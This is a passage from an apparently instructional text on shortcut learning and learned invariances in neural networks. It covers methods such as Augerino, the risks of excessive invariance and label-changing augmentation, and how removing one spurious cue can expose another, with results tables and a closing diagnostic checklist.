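With at least three environments, a developer can leave out each one in turn, train and choose $\lambda$ using the others, and measure accuracy on the one left out. If networks trained with the penalty are no more accurate on the environments left out than equally well-tuned ERM networks, there is no good reason to use the penalty.

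## When the learned invariance is wrong or incomplete

All the methods so far train a network to ignore factors chosen by the developer or identified using a first network or a set of environments. If the choice of factors is wrong, training the network to ignore them more effectively makes the classifier worse. If the choice is incomplete, the classifier can fail in ways that don't show up in the usual scores.

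### Rotations and colours that change the label

If a developer trains a network on all ten digits and rotates them by up to 180 degrees, the training set will contain upside-down 6s labelled "6" and upright 9s labelled "9", and the network can do little better than guess between them. Random recolouring can cause the same problem. Some closely related bird species differ mainly in plumage colour, so recolouring removes the feature that separates them.

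When a network has learned to ignore a difference that separates classes, its accuracy falls on unaltered images, and the errors are concentrated in a few pairs of classes, such as 6 and 9. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the network mistakes each class for each other class, shows these pairs. The remedy is to train with a narrower range of angles or colours for every class. Exempting only the 6s and 9s would let the network use rotation as a shortcut, because any digit with a large tilt would be neither a 6 nor a 9.

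Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced Augerino, a method that learns the range from the training data. For rotation, it works like this:

1. Draw a random number $\epsilon$ between −1 and 1 for each image, and rotate the image by $\epsilon\theta$.
2. Compute the classification loss on the rotated image.
3. Subtract a small reward for a wide range.
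4. Update the network's parameters $w$ and the range $\theta$ together.

If $R_\phi$ stands for a rotation by $\phi$, the objective is

$$\min_{w,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_w(R_{\epsilon\theta}\,x),\, y)\big] - \lambda\,\theta^2$$

As long as the rotations leave the label unchanged, the loss is almost flat in $\theta$, and even a tiny reward widens the range. Once rotated 6s start to look like 9s, the loss rises sharply and the widening stops, so the exact value of $\lambda$ hardly matters. At test time, the method averages the network's outputs over several random rotations.

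Augerino learned a wide range of rotations on digits rotated by any angle, and reached 98.9% accuracy. A harder test used two video-game characters and four labels, one for each character upright and one for each upside down. The images were tilted by up to 45 degrees from either position. Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees each way, the widest that never turns an upright figure into an upside-down one. In a third test, the label was the angle of a rotated face, and the learned range shrank to less than 0.2 degrees. A network with full rotation invariance built into its architecture failed the last two tests.

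The benefit on ordinary photographs was smaller. Augerino scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10 with four altered copies of each image, compared with 92.6% for a fixed set of augmentations. With one copy it scored 92.2%, so the advantage depended on the extra copies.

Augerino is also poorly suited to removing a shortcut. In the 2-versus-7 task, random recolouring raises the training loss because colour helps to predict the label. A version of Augerino for colour would probably narrow the range of recolouring and keep the shortcut.

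### When the angle is the answer

In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) study spurious correlations in regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. In one of their datasets, every image shows the digit 2, rotated by between 0 and 180 degrees, on a red, blue, green or yellow background, and the network has to predict the angle. Each colour has 450 training images in its own 45-degree range and only 50 in each of the other three. In this task, rotation is the core feature and colour is the spurious attribute. A rotation-invariant encoder would be useless because it discards the angle, and the best constant answer, 90 degrees, is wrong by 45 degrees on average.

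ERM's average error was 12.9 degrees on a test set where all combinations of colour and angle were equally common. The error was 7.5 degrees for combinations with more than 100 training images and 13.5 degrees for those with none. It was highest, at 20.2 degrees, for combinations with 20 to 100 images, so the number of training images poorly predicts where a network will fail.

Xu and colleagues also gave a classification task and a regression task the same correlation with colour. The classifier failed almost completely on digits whose class didn't usually appear in that colour, while the regression error grew gradually as the angle moved further from the colour's usual angles. Because the tester chooses how to divide a regression task into groups, it makes sense to also plot the error against the angle for each colour.

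Augmentation can still help in the angle task if it changes the label too. When a program turns a red digit by 60 degrees and adds 60 to its label, red digits stop clustering at the angles typical of red. Software can't change a person's age in a photo this way, so Xu and colleagues instead give more weight to rare combinations of target value and group, pooling the counts of neighbouring values and similar groups. With race as the spurious attribute, the better of their two versions lowered both errors in predicting age slightly, the average from 7.39 to 7.22 years and that of the worst racial group from 9.19 to 8.71. Ordinary reweighting by inverse frequency raised the average error to 8.42 years, presumably because a few images received very large weights.

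### Ignoring a change that matters

Training can also make a network insensitive to the core feature itself. Researchers call this excessive invariance, and it conflicts with a common goal in security research, which is to stop an attacker from changing a network's answer by altering the pixels slightly. That goal requires

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

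Closing the two gaps in a 3 turns it into an 8. If this takes a change smaller than $\varepsilon$, a network that keeps the same label under every change smaller than $\varepsilon$ must give both digits the same label and get one of them wrong. A smaller $\varepsilon$ avoids this error but doesn't protect the network against larger changes that don't affect the correct label. For example, shifting a whole digit by two pixels usually changes more pixel values than closing the gaps in a 3, so no single $\varepsilon$ suits both. The usual robustness test can't detect the error because it assigns every altered image the label of the original, and so counts "3" as the right answer for the 8.

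Augmentation has the same weakness if some edits change the true class but not the label. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested this on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. The training images had randomly swapped backgrounds. In some of them, Alavi also pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the old label, to imitate a faulty image editor. When 5% of the training images were mislabelled this way, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The share of swapped-bird pictures that the network classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%.

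So few bad edits do so much harm because the watermark, which matched the label in 90% of the training images, was still available as a shortcut. If 10% of the images show the wrong bird, the bird also matches the label only 90% of the time and is no better a guide than the watermark. A linear model in the paper gives this 10% as the limit for equally common classes, and a corrected limit of 3% for the actual dataset, where one class makes up only 21% of the images. If the edits also randomise the watermark, the limit rises to 21%. Both corrected limits fit the experiment, but this is only moderate support for the theory because Alavi derived the correction after the original predictions had failed.

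A consistency penalty makes bad edits more harmful. When 10% of the edits were bad, worst-group accuracy was 96.9% without a KL penalty and 85.9% with one, presumably because the penalty pushes the model to give similar outputs for two different birds.

Automatic checks may not catch these edits. Alavi also trained a network to generate edits, and it tended to paint over the object. CLIP, the checker, accepted 79% to 92% of those images, so a person should look at a random sample. Fifty edits without a mistake are not quite enough for the bird task, because a sample of that size would contain no bad edits one time in twenty even if 5.8% of all edits were bad. Ruling out a rate of 3% with the same confidence takes about 100 edits without a mistake.

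Even correct edits can remove useful information. In one test, Wang and colleagues removed fine detail from CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding a squared-distance penalty to the augmentation raised the invariance score from 94.1% to 100% and per-image worst-case accuracy from 76.5% to 79.4%. But accuracy on the original photographs fell from 88.5% without augmentation to 86.3% with it, and to 82.0% with the penalty added. The same penalty barely reduced accuracy on handwritten digits, which are easy to read without fine detail.

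With a KL penalty, average accuracy on the digits was 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 41 points over three runs. Two runs at 98% and one at 10% would produce these numbers, so one network had probably collapsed to nearly the same output for every image.

The most direct check for excessive invariance reverses the usual test by changing the core feature, leaving the nuisance factor alone, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

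### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Waterbirds has one known shortcut, but real photographs often have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this. The background (urban or rural) and the object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each independently match the type of car in 95% of the training images. Both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The training set has 8,000 images, according to the supplement to the conference version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), so only about 20 show a car with two misleading cues.

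Worst-group accuracy usually reflects the images in which both cues mislead. It can't show which shortcut is responsible, or whether a method has made one of them worse. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps. Each is the accuracy on images with a misleading background, a misleading object or both, minus the average accuracy weighted by the training shares:

| Method | Shortcut labels in training | Average | Background gap | Object gap | Gap with both |
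|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Environment inference, 1 epoch | None | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| Environment inference, 2 epochs | None | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

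Group DRO using only background labels raises accuracy on images with two misleading cues from 28.4% to 39.5%, but lowers it from 86.4% to 69.1% on images where the object is the only misleading cue. Reporting only worst-group accuracy would hide this drop.

Alavi explains this with a simple sum. In the linear model, each cue adds its strength to the score for the right label if it matches the label, and subtracts it if it misleads. The prediction is right if the total is positive. Suppose the car has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5:

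| Misleading cues | Network uses everything | Background removed | Both shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Background | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Object | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Both | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Once training removes the background, a matching background can no longer outweigh a misleading object, so the object outweighs the car. The lowest total still rises from −3.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that in this model the worst group never gets worse as training removes more shortcuts. Training doesn't need to remove all of them, as long as the core feature outweighs those that remain.

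Li and colleagues interpret a wider gap as greater reliance on the other shortcut. In the example, however, the object's strength stays at 2.5, so a gap can widen even when the network's reliance on the object doesn't change.

The same thing happened with the bird photographs. Training on swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

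Methods that infer the shortcut from an early network tend to find only one at a time. After one epoch on UrbanCars, an ERM network's predictions matched the background for 83% of the validation images and the co-occurring object for 61%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Environment inference mainly reduced reliance on the background when it used the network from the first epoch, and on the object when it used the network from the second (see table). Just Train Twice had the same problem in a milder form.

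The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar one to the test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training with augmentation meant to reduce reliance on texture seemed to strengthen this shortcut: the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three photographs.

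As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which fits a separate last layer for each kind of augmentation. Another classifier estimates which kind of shift a test image shows and weights the layers accordingly. The ensemble had small gaps for both shortcuts, but the developer must know what the shortcuts are and have software that can alter them.

### Outside the trained range and the named shortcuts

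An invariance that training has produced for some angles or ages need not extend to others. Xu and colleagues removed several age ranges from a set of face photographs. ERM's average error was 10.1 years at ages that remained in the training set, 13.5 in the gaps between them and 25.7 beyond the youngest and oldest. Their weighting method reduced the last figure to 20.9, which is still twice the error at covered ages. (The overall errors are identical to those in a separate experiment with 10% of the training data, so one set may be a copying mistake.)

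Averaging a network's outputs over a limited range of rotations does not guarantee invariance even within that range. Benton and colleagues point out that if the range is 90 degrees either way, the averages for an upright image and the same image turned 90 degrees have only half their angles in common. Training usually makes the outputs similar anyway, but accuracy near the edge of the range should be tested separately.

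Training a network to ignore one shortcut doesn't make it ignore others. Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, to photographs of cats and dogs, and trained a network on images with four of them randomised. On groups where only the other four could mislead the network, accuracy fell by 42 points on average.

These networks were not pretrained, which affects the choice of remedy. In a version with four shortcuts, refitting only the last layer on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. With a pretrained network on the bird photographs, the same two methods gave 95.7% and 98.2%. The finding that ERM encoders usually retain the core feature therefore seems to depend on pretraining.

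Testing shortcuts one at a time can also miss them when a classifier uses several. If the core feature has a strength of 2 and two shortcuts have 1.5 each, reversing either shortcut leaves a total of 2, so the prediction stays right. Reversing both gives −1, which makes it wrong. With eight shortcuts, a test that counted changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the network's scores found all eight. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses matched pairs of UrbanCars images that differ in the background, the object, or both. Such joint changes are a sensible addition to any test.

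Finding shortcuts that nobody has named is harder. Alavi's method captions images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and compares them with images that it classifies correctly and with high confidence. A language model suggests possible shortcuts from the differences, and the method tests them by editing images. It identified the background as a shortcut on Waterbirds and found both shortcuts on UrbanCars, but it apparently can't yet remove many of the shortcuts it can identify. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 94.1% when the benchmark's own software made the edits and 72.0% when an image generator made them, against 20.0% for ERM. On CelebA, the generated edits gave no improvement. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the type of background.

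### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High average accuracy, low worst-group accuracy | Reliance on a shortcut | Refit the last layer on balanced held-out images. If accuracy stays low, the encoder may lack the core feature. |
| High invariance score, low accuracy on original images | The "nuisance" bears on the label, or the outputs have collapsed | Look at the confusion matrix, then try a narrower range or a weaker penalty. |
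| Prediction stays the same when the core feature changes | Edits that change the label, or a penalty that is too strong | Inspect about 100 random edits and retrain without the penalty. |
| Worst-group accuracy rises, but another group gets worse | A second shortcut | Measure accuracy with each cue misleading alone and with both. |
| No single edit changes a prediction, but accuracy drops in new settings | Several shortcuts that support one another, or missing coverage | Measure changes in the scores and alter several cues at once. |
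| Accuracy falls sharply beyond certain angles or colours | Training images don't cover them | Plot accuracy against the angle or colour, then add images where it falls. |
| Contrastive pairs bring no gain over ERM | Wrong guesses of the spurious attribute | Compare the guesses with labels on validation images, class by class. |
| A penalty across environments brings no gain over ERM | Too few environments, or too similar ones | Compare how strongly the suspected shortcut predicts the label in each environment. |
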